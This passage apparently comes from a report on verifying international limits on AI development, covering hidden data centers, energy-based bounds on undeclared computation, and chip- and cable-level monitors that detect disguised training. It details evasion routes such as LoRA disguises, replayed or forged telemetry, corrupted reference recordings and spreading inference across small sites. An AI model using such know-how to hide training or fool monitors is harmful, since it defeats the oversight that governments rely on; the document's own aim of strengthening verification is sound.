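Mines and excavated caverns hide the building, and Teague and colleagues note that the operator can present construction as mining or civil engineering. Technicians can also reach the equipment, a major advantage over the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common repairs, such as reseating a network connector, require someone on site.

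An underground data center still has to release its heat. Removing 100 MW with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 5,500 cubic meters of air per second, which requires very large vents and fans. Water cooling requires a river, a lake or the sea nearby. Excavation adds years and leaves rock to dispose of. Intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, although Scher and Thiergart say these may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel.

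Data centers would be harder to hide in orbit. A spacecraft has no air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate it. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an estimate by Starcloud, a company developing orbital data centers, that a two-sided radiator at 20 °C releases about 633 watts per square meter. At that rate, a 1 MW data center would need about 1,600 square meters of radiator, and a 100 MW one about 16 hectares. Other countries can see rocket launches and track objects far smaller than that, so an orbital data center would not be secret. An agreement would still have to cover it explicitly, because grid meters and building inspectors could not monitor it.

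### Why a limit in megawatts loses force

Suppose an agreement required every site above 100 MW to accept inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After five years, a site could therefore do as much computing with 9.5 MW as it once did with 100 MW. To cover the same amount of computing, the threshold would have to fall by about 38% every year. The projections for Google's Omaha site show the same trend.

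Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the computing needed for a given result. If that requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, the power needed after *t* years is

$$P_t = \frac{P_0}{(1.6 \times a)^t}$$

If algorithms halved the requirement every year (*a* = 2), a project that needs 100 MW today would need about 10 MW in two years and 3 MW in three. It would become too small for satellites to detect reliably before most governments finished negotiating a revision. Lowering the limit also increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, many times the number above 10 MW.

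A violator benefits from more efficient chips only if they can get new ones. If chip tracking worked, hidden sites would be limited to the hardware they had when the agreement began, and only better algorithms would help them. This is another reason to combine a power limit with control of the chip supply.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about fixed thresholds because it compares a covert project with the rest of the world. In its plan, the United States and China let monitored computing capacity grow and restrict algorithmic research, since secret projects can copy algorithms but not chips. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have only 0.25% of the world's capacity and should fall far behind. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic objects that researchers might still publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case, neither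 the covert project's lag nor a limit on power would offer much protection. Another participant argues that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which would make a small laboratory unlikely to discover such an algorithm.

### Inference on a few racks

Inference can run at much smaller sites than training. A site only needs enough chips to hold the finished model in memory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that around ten chips are enough for some of the best models of 2024, though serving users efficiently might take about 128. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 128 H100s draw about 170 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use.

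Copies of a model also don't have to exchange corrections while they run. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 needs at most about 85 kilobytes of text data per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than it would exchange during ordinary training. An operator could spread 100,000 H100s over nearly 800 such groups in different towns without slowing any of them. Together they would draw as much power as one large site, but no single building would draw enough to stand out.

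Finding and shutting down every large data center could end the biggest training runs but leave copies of an existing model running elsewhere. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's parameters inside a few monitored data centers, with security strong enough to stop the operator's own government from removing them. They think it would probably be infeasible to control all consumer hardware if a dangerous model could run on it.

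## What a site's total energy use says about how much computing it did

Once a verifier knows where a site is, it still has to work out how much computing the chips there are doing. A power meter can only narrow the answer, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip's utilization, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, ranges from under 1% to around 90%. A power reading might therefore give the verifier only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

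An operator could exploit the fact that different jobs can produce the same power reading. Suppose that, for a given reading, one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first and A on the second, doing 400 units of work in all. It then claims the opposite assignment, which fits both readings but accounts for only 200 units of work, so the other 200 stay hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to assign jobs efficiently, which would make the false claim unacceptable.

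Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computing could go undetected by an ideal meter, then measured the quantities in their formula on Nvidia's A100 chip.

### Why the same energy fits different amounts of work

Their model splits a chip's power into two parts:

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

*P* is the power at time *t*, *F* is the number of operations per second, and *r* is the energy used per operation. *P*<sub>0</sub> is overhead, the power that does not depend on the number of operations, such as leakage and idle draw. The meter measures only *P*. If 200 watts go into operations, the chip might be doing 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

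The cost per operation comes from the switching of transistors:

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,K\,V^2}{N}$$

Here *K* is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, α is the fraction of it that switches in one clock cycle, *V* is the supply voltage and *N* is the number of operations completed per cycle. The operator can influence the energy used per operation. Shorter number formats need less circuitry per operation. Multiplying zeros flips few bits, while some data flip almost all of them. Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than using data already on the chip. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so clock speed matters even though it is not in the formula.

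Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. Format mattered most, typically changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The data changed it by a factor of 1.88 and the memory location by only 1.04. They could not control the clock speed, so they used general knowledge of chips to estimate that voltage changes it by a factor of about 1.5. The measurements ranged 25-fold, from 0.786 picojoules per operation for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit multiplications of the data that took the most energy.

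### The largest computation a meter could miss

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot tamper with the meter, which Kimpson and colleagues treat as perfectly accurate. It also assumes that the declared work ran, which the verifier would have to confirm separately, for example by re-running samples. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock and the format of any hidden work.

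"Operations" here means all the operations the hardware executes, including repeats. Training software often repeats some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations that might really have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The declaration has to count the repeats, or an honest developer's run will appear to have used too much energy for the operations declared.

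The measure of what the meter could miss is called beta:

$$\beta = \frac{C_{\text{hid}}}{C_{\text{max}}}$$

*C*<sub>hid</sub> is the largest number of hidden operations that the power record cannot exclude. *C*<sub>max</sub> is the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format. If β is 0.2, the operator could have used up to 20% of the machine's capacity for hidden work.

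Energy sets one limit on hidden work. Suppose the operator declares *C*<sub>dec</sub> operations, and that an honest run could cost anywhere from *r*<sub>lo</sub> to *r*<sub>hi</sub> per operation. The verifier has to accept any total that an expensive honest run could explain. A cheating operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps overhead low and spends the difference on hidden operations:

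$$C_{\text{hid}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}}$$

Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy, and *r*<sub>hid</sub> is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *C*<sub>dec</sub>/*C*<sub>max</sub>. Dividing both sides by *C*<sub>max</sub> gives the energy limit:

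$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{max}}}$$

Machine time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h* for anything else. If the hidden format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

For example, an A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. If declared 16-bit work takes half the period, β<sub>time</sub> is 0.5 × 2 = 1, meaning the machine could do as many 8-bit operations in the remaining half as 16-bit operations in the whole period. β can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations faster.

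Hidden work must fit within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. More declared work makes extra energy use easier to hide but leaves less time for hidden work. Since the operator chooses *h*, a cautious verifier must assume the value that allows the most hidden work.

### What the A100 measurements showed

For declared 16-bit work, Kimpson and colleagues measured costs of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. To find the cost of hidden work, they added different amounts of it to a fixed 10-second run and recorded how much the total energy rose. The cheapest hidden operations, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, cost at least 0.51 picojoules. Overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a chip that had not started any work to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. An allowance for meter error widened that gap from 33 to 41 watts. With these figures, the two limits are approximately

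$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = 2.14\,h + 0.26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta_{\text{time}} = 2\,(1 - h)$$

They cross at *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work 16% larger than the machine's full capacity in the declared format. For the half-used machine, the energy limit is 1.33, which would not prevent the operator from hiding a full period's worth of work.

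The result assumes that the verifier can check the number format of the declared work. Otherwise, an honest run could use anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a gap 17 times as wide as when the format can be checked.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried hiding work, because an upper bound does not show that anyone could hide that much in practice. They compared pairs of 10-second runs with the same declared work. One run processed data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. The other processed data that takes less energy and used the savings for hidden 8-bit operations. When the declared work used 10% of the machine's capacity, the first run consumed about 1,291 joules and the second about 1,279, even though the second included hidden work equal to 19% of capacity. The most they could hide without failing the energy test was 41% of capacity, when the declared work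 used 21.6%.

The demonstrated 0.41 is far below the calculated 1.16 partly because the calculation combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work, and perhaps no real run can achieve all three at once. The calculation also uses published peak speeds. On the tested chip, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and using that measured ratio would lower the worst case to 0.91. The half-used machine could then hide about 0.62 of its capacity instead of all of it.

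However, the chip's clock stayed within 3% of a constant speed during the energy measurements. An operator who deliberately varied the clock could widen the range of energy used per unit of computing, so 1.16 is not a firm upper limit either.

### How much each extra check helps

The verifier can narrow the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

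| Added check or assumption | What it changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | Declared work costs 1.10–2.19 picojoules per operation | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | That range shrinks to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles a tested language-model layer | Minimum hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
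| The chip is in use, with data in its memory | The gap in overhead shrinks from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the work on the verifier's own chips shows how much energy it should have used with its actual data. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Measurements on other A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a slightly larger difference of 0.05 picojoules. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, their figure for chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

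Re-running helps little if the verifier does not know the operator's clock speed, because the voltage could have been different and β therefore stays near 1. To establish the clock speed, the chip might report it securely, the site might lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up radiation at the clock's frequency. None of these methods is ready for use, so a verifier could not yet achieve 0.34 or any of the lower figures.

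The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the violator wants to compute. Multiplying zeros produces nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues measured an 8-bit version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, processing real text. Each operation used about five times as much energy as multiplying zeros. This makes the demonstration of 0.41 less worrying, because its hidden operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, and the same energy would have been enough for language-model work equal to about 9% of the machine's capacity. But other useful work may need less energy per operation, and an inspector cannot tell from a power meter which kind of work the violator chose.

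A milder assumption is that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, which is likely for a leading model. This assumption alone lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work. Overhead accounts for about 70% of the final 0.059. Measuring overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument would reduce β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide declared work among chips. If the same shares applied to 10,000 A100s, a β of 1.16 would allow 10<sup>24</sup> hidden operations, the level that MIRI's draft treaty prohibits, in about three days. A β of 0.059 would allow them in about two months. A large site could therefore secretly exceed a low computing limit even under the conditions in the table that most favor the verifier. The bounds on hidden computing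 might also be looser in practice, because the experiments used the chip's built-in energy counter. An outside meter, especially one for the whole site, also measures overhead that the verifier would have to estimate and subtract.

### Counting busy hours instead of operations

Baker and colleagues describe a way to use power readings without converting them into operations. The meter shows only how many hours each chip was active, and the verifier compares the total with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

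$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

A declared run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on H100s, at 50% utilization, would take about 560,000 chip-hours. If the meters showed 700,000 active chip-hours, the other 140,000 would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

But an honest operator whose software achieved only 40% utilization would also need about 700,000 hours. A verifier that insists on 50% would wrongly accuse this operator, while one that accepts 40% would let a cheating operator with better software use the difference for undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues suggest offering operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency.

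### Confirming a halt

A low power reading is easier to interpret than a high one. Whatever the chips are doing, they cannot do more operations than the available energy allows:

$$\text{operations} \le \text{energy} \times \text{operations per joule of the most efficient chip}$$

At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a chip running at peak speed performs roughly 7.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations require about 365 megawatt-hours. A site limited to 42 kilowatts would need a year to use that much, and a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year would correspond to 42 megawatts. The verifier should set the power limit lower than this, since 8-bit numbers or a slower clock could get more operations from each joule, and lower still if the operator might have better chips. With that margin, the power limit caps the number of operations for every workload, so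 the verifier does not have to trust any declaration about what ran.

The simplest such ceiling is a complete power shutoff, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the fallback when other checks give too little assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutoff reliable even then for chips in a monitored building, because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point.

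Idle chips still draw power, which makes a halt harder to confirm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded an average of 72.5 watts for each idle H100, against about 695 watts in a heavy benchmark. At those rates, 10,000 idle H100s would draw 725 kilowatts. The site's chips would draw the same amount if the operator ran about 1,040 of them at full load and unplugged the rest. At peak speed, those 1,040 could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 11 days.

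Idle power also depends on what the operator leaves in memory. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 Nvidia chips of six types at a university for 31 days. All six types drew well above their baseline when a program was loaded but doing almost nothing, often because it was waiting for data. In one example, an L40S drew about 110 watts in this state and 35 watts after the program ended. Across 10,000 L40S chips, the difference would be 750 kilowatts. If a verifier accepted "loaded but idle" as an explanation for that power, the operator could instead use it to run many chips at full speed.

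The operator should therefore disconnect the AI chips, not just stop giving them work. Separate meters on the AI racks would keep the building's other loads out of the reading.

A meter can also read zero while chips run on another supply. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the power reading with the site's cooling and heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, the verifier could measure how much coolant flows and how much it warms up:

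$$\text{heat removed} = \text{flow} \times \text{specific heat} \times \text{temperature rise}$$

Water flowing at 24 kilograms a second and warming by 10 °C carries away 1 MW of heat. If the electricity meter reads zero but the coolant keeps removing 1 MW, the equipment is getting power that the meter isn't recording. But a sensor on one cooling loop would miss racks cooled by air or by a different loop.

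The heat measurement has to continue for some time because equipment and water stay warm after a real shutdown, and a tank can delay the release of heat from a false one. About 2,000 cubic meters of water, less than an Olympic swimming pool holds, could absorb 1 MW for a day while warming by 10 °C. Sensors between the racks and the tank would detect that heat immediately, but sensors outdoors might miss it until the operator cooled the tank.

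Power and heat readings at a site cannot reveal chips that the operator has moved elsewhere. The draft treaty would require a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, and at least 14 days' notice and approval of each planned transfer. It would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an operator could not explain missing chips by calling them broken or surplus. But countries would have to update the register only every 90 days, and 1,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore need to count the chips when the halt began and keep monitoring them afterward.

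*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, with cameras inside pointed at the chips. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could put similar seals on a data center's open circuit breakers, so nobody could restore power through them without leaving evidence.

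## Telling training from other work by a chip's power draw

A chip's total energy use is a poor guide to how much computing it did, but moment-to-moment changes in its power draw are better evidence of the kind of work it was doing. The kind of work matters under an agreement that permits inference but bans large training runs. In 2026, three experiments on real chips tested whether a verifier could recognize training from these changes, even when someone had tried to disguise it.

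### How training differs from inference

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. The optimizer then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text must therefore use about three times as much energy as inference on the same text, however the operator arranges the work. A power reading doesn't show how much text the chip processed, which limits how much this ratio helps a verifier.

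The pattern of power draw over time is more useful. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured each chip's power every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and 405 runs of inference. During fine-tuning, the forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer stretch with more variation. The program occasionally saved a copy of the model, and power then fell close to that of an idle chip.

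During inference, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a burst of power, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Generation uses less power because the chip spends much of the time fetching data from memory. Wang and colleagues found that when a chip served requests continuously, its power did not drop to the idle level between requests but could still rise and fall regularly. This can happen when requests of similar length start together and so finish together, so a regular rhythm is not enough to identify training.

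The optimizer update is a more distinctive sign of training, because inference has no such step. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) expect memory speed to limit the update, since it moves a lot of data and involves little arithmetic. In their recordings, the current fluctuated less for a moment during the update, and most of the remaining fluctuation was at low frequencies, unlike the noise from an idle chip.

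### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips take readings such as their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, and software on the host computer can collect these without slowing the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. They collected 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the training as something else.

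They then built a classifier, a program that uses labeled examples to sort new recordings into categories. It was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees. For each 30-second window, it used 166 numbers calculated from the readings, such as how much the power varied and whether the variation repeated. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training as training.

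This is a good result for a single test, but a monitor repeats the test all day. A chip doing only permitted work produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds in 24 hours. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would mean about 88 false flags a day, or 880,000 across 10,000 chips. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and a verifier could wait for several flags in a row before acting, so the number of investigations could be far lower, though the experiment does not show by how much.

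When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip type out of the examples and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was still at least 99.4%. But classifiers built from a single consumer chip often got fewer than half of the windows right on data center chips, so the examples need to come from varied hardware.

Disguised training was harder to recognize. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises, tested them against the current classifier and then added them to its examples. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A verifier can't have examples of disguises that nobody has used yet, so they also held out each of their 20 families of disguise in turn and tested a classifier built without it. On average, these classifiers detected 92.2% of the disguised training, but the detection rate was below 90% for five families.

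The worst result, 42.6%, came when the evader knew how the classifier worked and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to an existing model instead of changing the whole model. Developers don't use LoRA to train a leading model from scratch, so this failure is more serious for an agreement that restricts fine-tuning than for one that restricts only the largest training runs.

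### Why the chip's own readings are hard to trust

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but software under the operator's control collects them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. An operator could also replay readings from permitted work while the chip was training, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help against this.

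*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip should sign its measurements with its own private key, so that a verifier can confirm which chip they came from. A signature alone would not prove that the measurements were new, or that nobody had tampered with the software that made them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also call for protection against replays, a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the verifier, and a secure startup process for the monitoring software. Their experiment included none of these.

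Monfared and colleagues doubt that such protections would stop a well-funded operator, because researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves built into processors. They instead tested timed puzzles, in which the verifier sends the chip a calculation and measures how long the answer takes. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer, so the test can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training.

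Even a power reading that nobody has falsified can be inaccurate. Yang et al. (2023) ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, and the power draws reported by Nvidia's tool ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Averaging over 30 seconds should smooth out much of this error, but a brief event such as an optimizer update could go unrecorded.

An outside meter can also detect work that a chip's power readings miss. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. Under some of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy. A wall meter could therefore have exposed these disguises even if they fooled the classifier that used the chip's readings.

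### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that responds to changes in current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million samples a second. The operator's software can change the readings of such an off-chip sensor only by changing the work that the chip does.

The 930 ordinary recordings lasted five seconds each. In 680 of them, the chip ran one of 17 open models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, doing either inference or one of three variants of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and idling. A random forest first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It classified 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right about 55% of the time.

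The probe was faster than it needed to be. Almost all of the signal from AI work lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 samples. Cheaper equipment might therefore be enough.

One weakness is that the inference recordings contained only prompt reading. Prompt reading is hard to distinguish from training because it is almost the same calculation as training's forward pass. But a chatbot also has to generate answers, which loads the chip very differently, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake answer generation for training.

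Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises on all 17 models, producing another 680 recordings. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% of disguised LoRA training. In those recordings, the optimizer update takes up about 1% of the five seconds, so it barely changes the averages that the classifier uses. Adding a rule for detecting the brief dip in power during the update raised detection to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused a few when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

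### The cost of disguise

The disguises also slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown for four of the models, whose training throughput fell by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. An operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to finish the same amount of training.

These slowdowns are larger than the 20% in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and a classifier given examples of other disguises still detected most of these. However, an operator with enough spare chips could tolerate the slowdowns. Four disguises are also too few to establish the smallest possible slowdown, since another disguise might slow the work less. The figures for LoRA, though, understate the slowdown, because Gargiulo and Kulp used full fine-tuning for comparison, and ordinary LoRA is generally much faster.

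### Checking a chip against its declared work

To build a classifier, a verifier has to collect examples of forbidden work, usually on its own chips, and anticipate how an operator might disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the alternative of comparing new readings with a baseline of permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls this a signature check and found no earlier study that had tried it with an off-chip sensor.

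A classifier flags work that resembles training, while a signature check flags work that does not resemble what the operator declared. A signature check should be harder to evade because hidden training has to look like a specific permitted job, not just different from the known examples of training. However, a signature check also flags harmless work that the operator forgot to declare.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson built a statistical model from 680 five-second windows of this work, less than an hour in total. The model gives a new window a higher score the less it resembles the declared work. Kimpson then set a threshold that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of text generation and idling. The monitor raises an alarm when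 three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and setting it up requires no recordings of training.

The recordings from the test day contained 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, and for the rest the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. In separate recordings, the check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference on the same chip, and at least 99.9% of windows in which training was disguised in other ways.

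The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only about 28 minutes generating text and no time reading prompts. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. The experiment is strong evidence that the monitor can catch hidden training, but weak evidence that it would rarely raise false alarms when an honest operator's chips are busy.

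Kimpson also built a classifier from labeled recordings of the same chip, and it caught all 188 episodes too, so the experiment doesn't show that a signature check detects more than a classifier does under favorable conditions. A stronger argument for the signature check is that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, built from their own data, made errors on Kimpson's recordings. The version built with only ordinary examples completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the chip. The version that also had examples of disguises caught that run but flagged all of the permitted prompt reading as training. Neither version mistook text generation for training. These errors occurred even though both experiments used the same model of chip, and a verifier could not have predicted which errors would occur.

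### How a bad reference recording causes failures

A signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to build the model of declared work and another to set the alarm threshold, then changed each set to test its effect.

Some mistakes in the reference are obvious. When it contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An honest operator would complain about the false alarms, and the inspectors would realize that they had left something out of the reference.

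Other mistakes produce no alarms. If inspectors build the model from text generation alone but include idle periods when they set the threshold, the idle periods get high scores because they don't resemble text generation. Those scores push the threshold above the scores of hidden training. With this reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work.

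An operator could also corrupt the reference by training while the inspectors record it. When 18 of the 340 windows used to set the threshold, or 90 seconds, were training, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero. When training made up 7% of the recordings used to build the model, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary full fine-tuning, although it still flagged LoRA.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on detection | Alarms on declared work | Would a known test case reveal the fault? |
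|---|---|---|---|
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both parts | Flags training, but often when an alarm is already on | Almost constant while idle | The alarms already do |
| Idling used only for the threshold | Misses all 188 episodes | None | Yes, because it flags only 0.17% of undisguised training |
| 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | Misses one run of training beside inference | Fewer than before | No, because it still flags over 99% of undisguised training |
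| Training makes up 7% of the model's recordings | Misses full fine-tuning | No increase | Yes with full fine-tuning, no with LoRA |

A known test case is a training job that the verifier runs to check that the monitor reacts. In the second row, the threshold had risen above nearly everything, so even undisguised training failed to set off the monitor, which exposed the fault. In the third row, the threshold had risen only slightly, and undisguised training still exceeded it. Training that shared the chip with inference, which looks more like permitted work, did not. Test cases therefore need to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training might, and the verifier has to try several kinds.

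Even with testing, inspectors would need to supervise the recordings so that they know what the chip was running throughout. Kimpson compares the reference to the template used in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare other warheads with one they believe to be genuine, and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors with access to the code might have to live on site and have limited contact with their own country, to prevent leaks. They would have to look at the code again whenever the operator introduced a new type of work with a different signature.

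The recordings should also cover several days. In an additional test, a reference based on about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. Even with the full reference, the hidden training that looked most like permitted work scored only slightly above the threshold.

An alarm would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip did undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a program that performed every step of training but then discarded the updates, so no model improved.

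### From one chip to a data center

The experiments are much smaller than the training runs that an agreement would be likely to restrict:

| Experiment | Most chips in one run | Largest model trained | Did the disguises adapt to the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 70 billion parameters | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 21 billion | No |
| Kimpson | 1 | 168 million | No |

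Training may be easier to recognize when it uses more chips, because the chips have to exchange data in a regular pattern. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training under each of their four multi-chip disguises, even though the classifier had no examples of the disguise being tested. But they used eight chips in one machine, not thousands spread over many machines. Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model, whereas a real operator might serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand. A reference covering all of that would take longer to record, and its wider range of permitted patterns might leave more room for hidden training, though nobody has measured this.

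A more serious gap is that neither probe experiment tested an opponent who adapts to the monitor. When Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of their own classifier, up to 94% of the training escaped detection, until they added examples of those disguises. An operator who learned how a probe-based monitor worked might do as well against it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might also get around signature checks by finding a way to do the declared work in less chip time while keeping its physical signature, then using the time saved for something else.

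Both probe experiments used an H200 card with its own power cable, so a coil could go around the cable. The coil missed the current that the card drew through its slot. Chips in large training systems usually sit on shared boards without separate cables, so a verifier would need a different way to measure each one. At Kimpson's sampling rate, a probe produces about 35 gigabytes of data per chip per day, which equipment beside the rack would probably have to process.

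Operators might also object to such detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals to recover the architecture and parameters of AI models. The chip's own once-a-second readings should reveal less, but an operator could forge them. Baker and colleagues suggest taking coarser measurements with a meter on the power supply to each server, and protecting the meter with tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

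In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, power measurements are one of several ways to check what chips are doing, alongside inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and controls built into the chips. A state that agreed to all of these might also accept a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that verifiers will rarely get such close access and will mostly rely on meters for a whole rack or site, which measure the combined draw of many chips.

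## Telling training from other work at the site's power meter

One meter on a data center's main power supply is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. But that meter adds together the power of thousands of chips, which blurs most of the detail a probe can pick up. Large training runs are an exception, because their chips work in step and make the whole site's power rise and fall about once a second. The main evidence that a verifier could use this pattern comes from a simulation, but the swings themselves are well documented because grid operators and data center engineers are trying to eliminate them.

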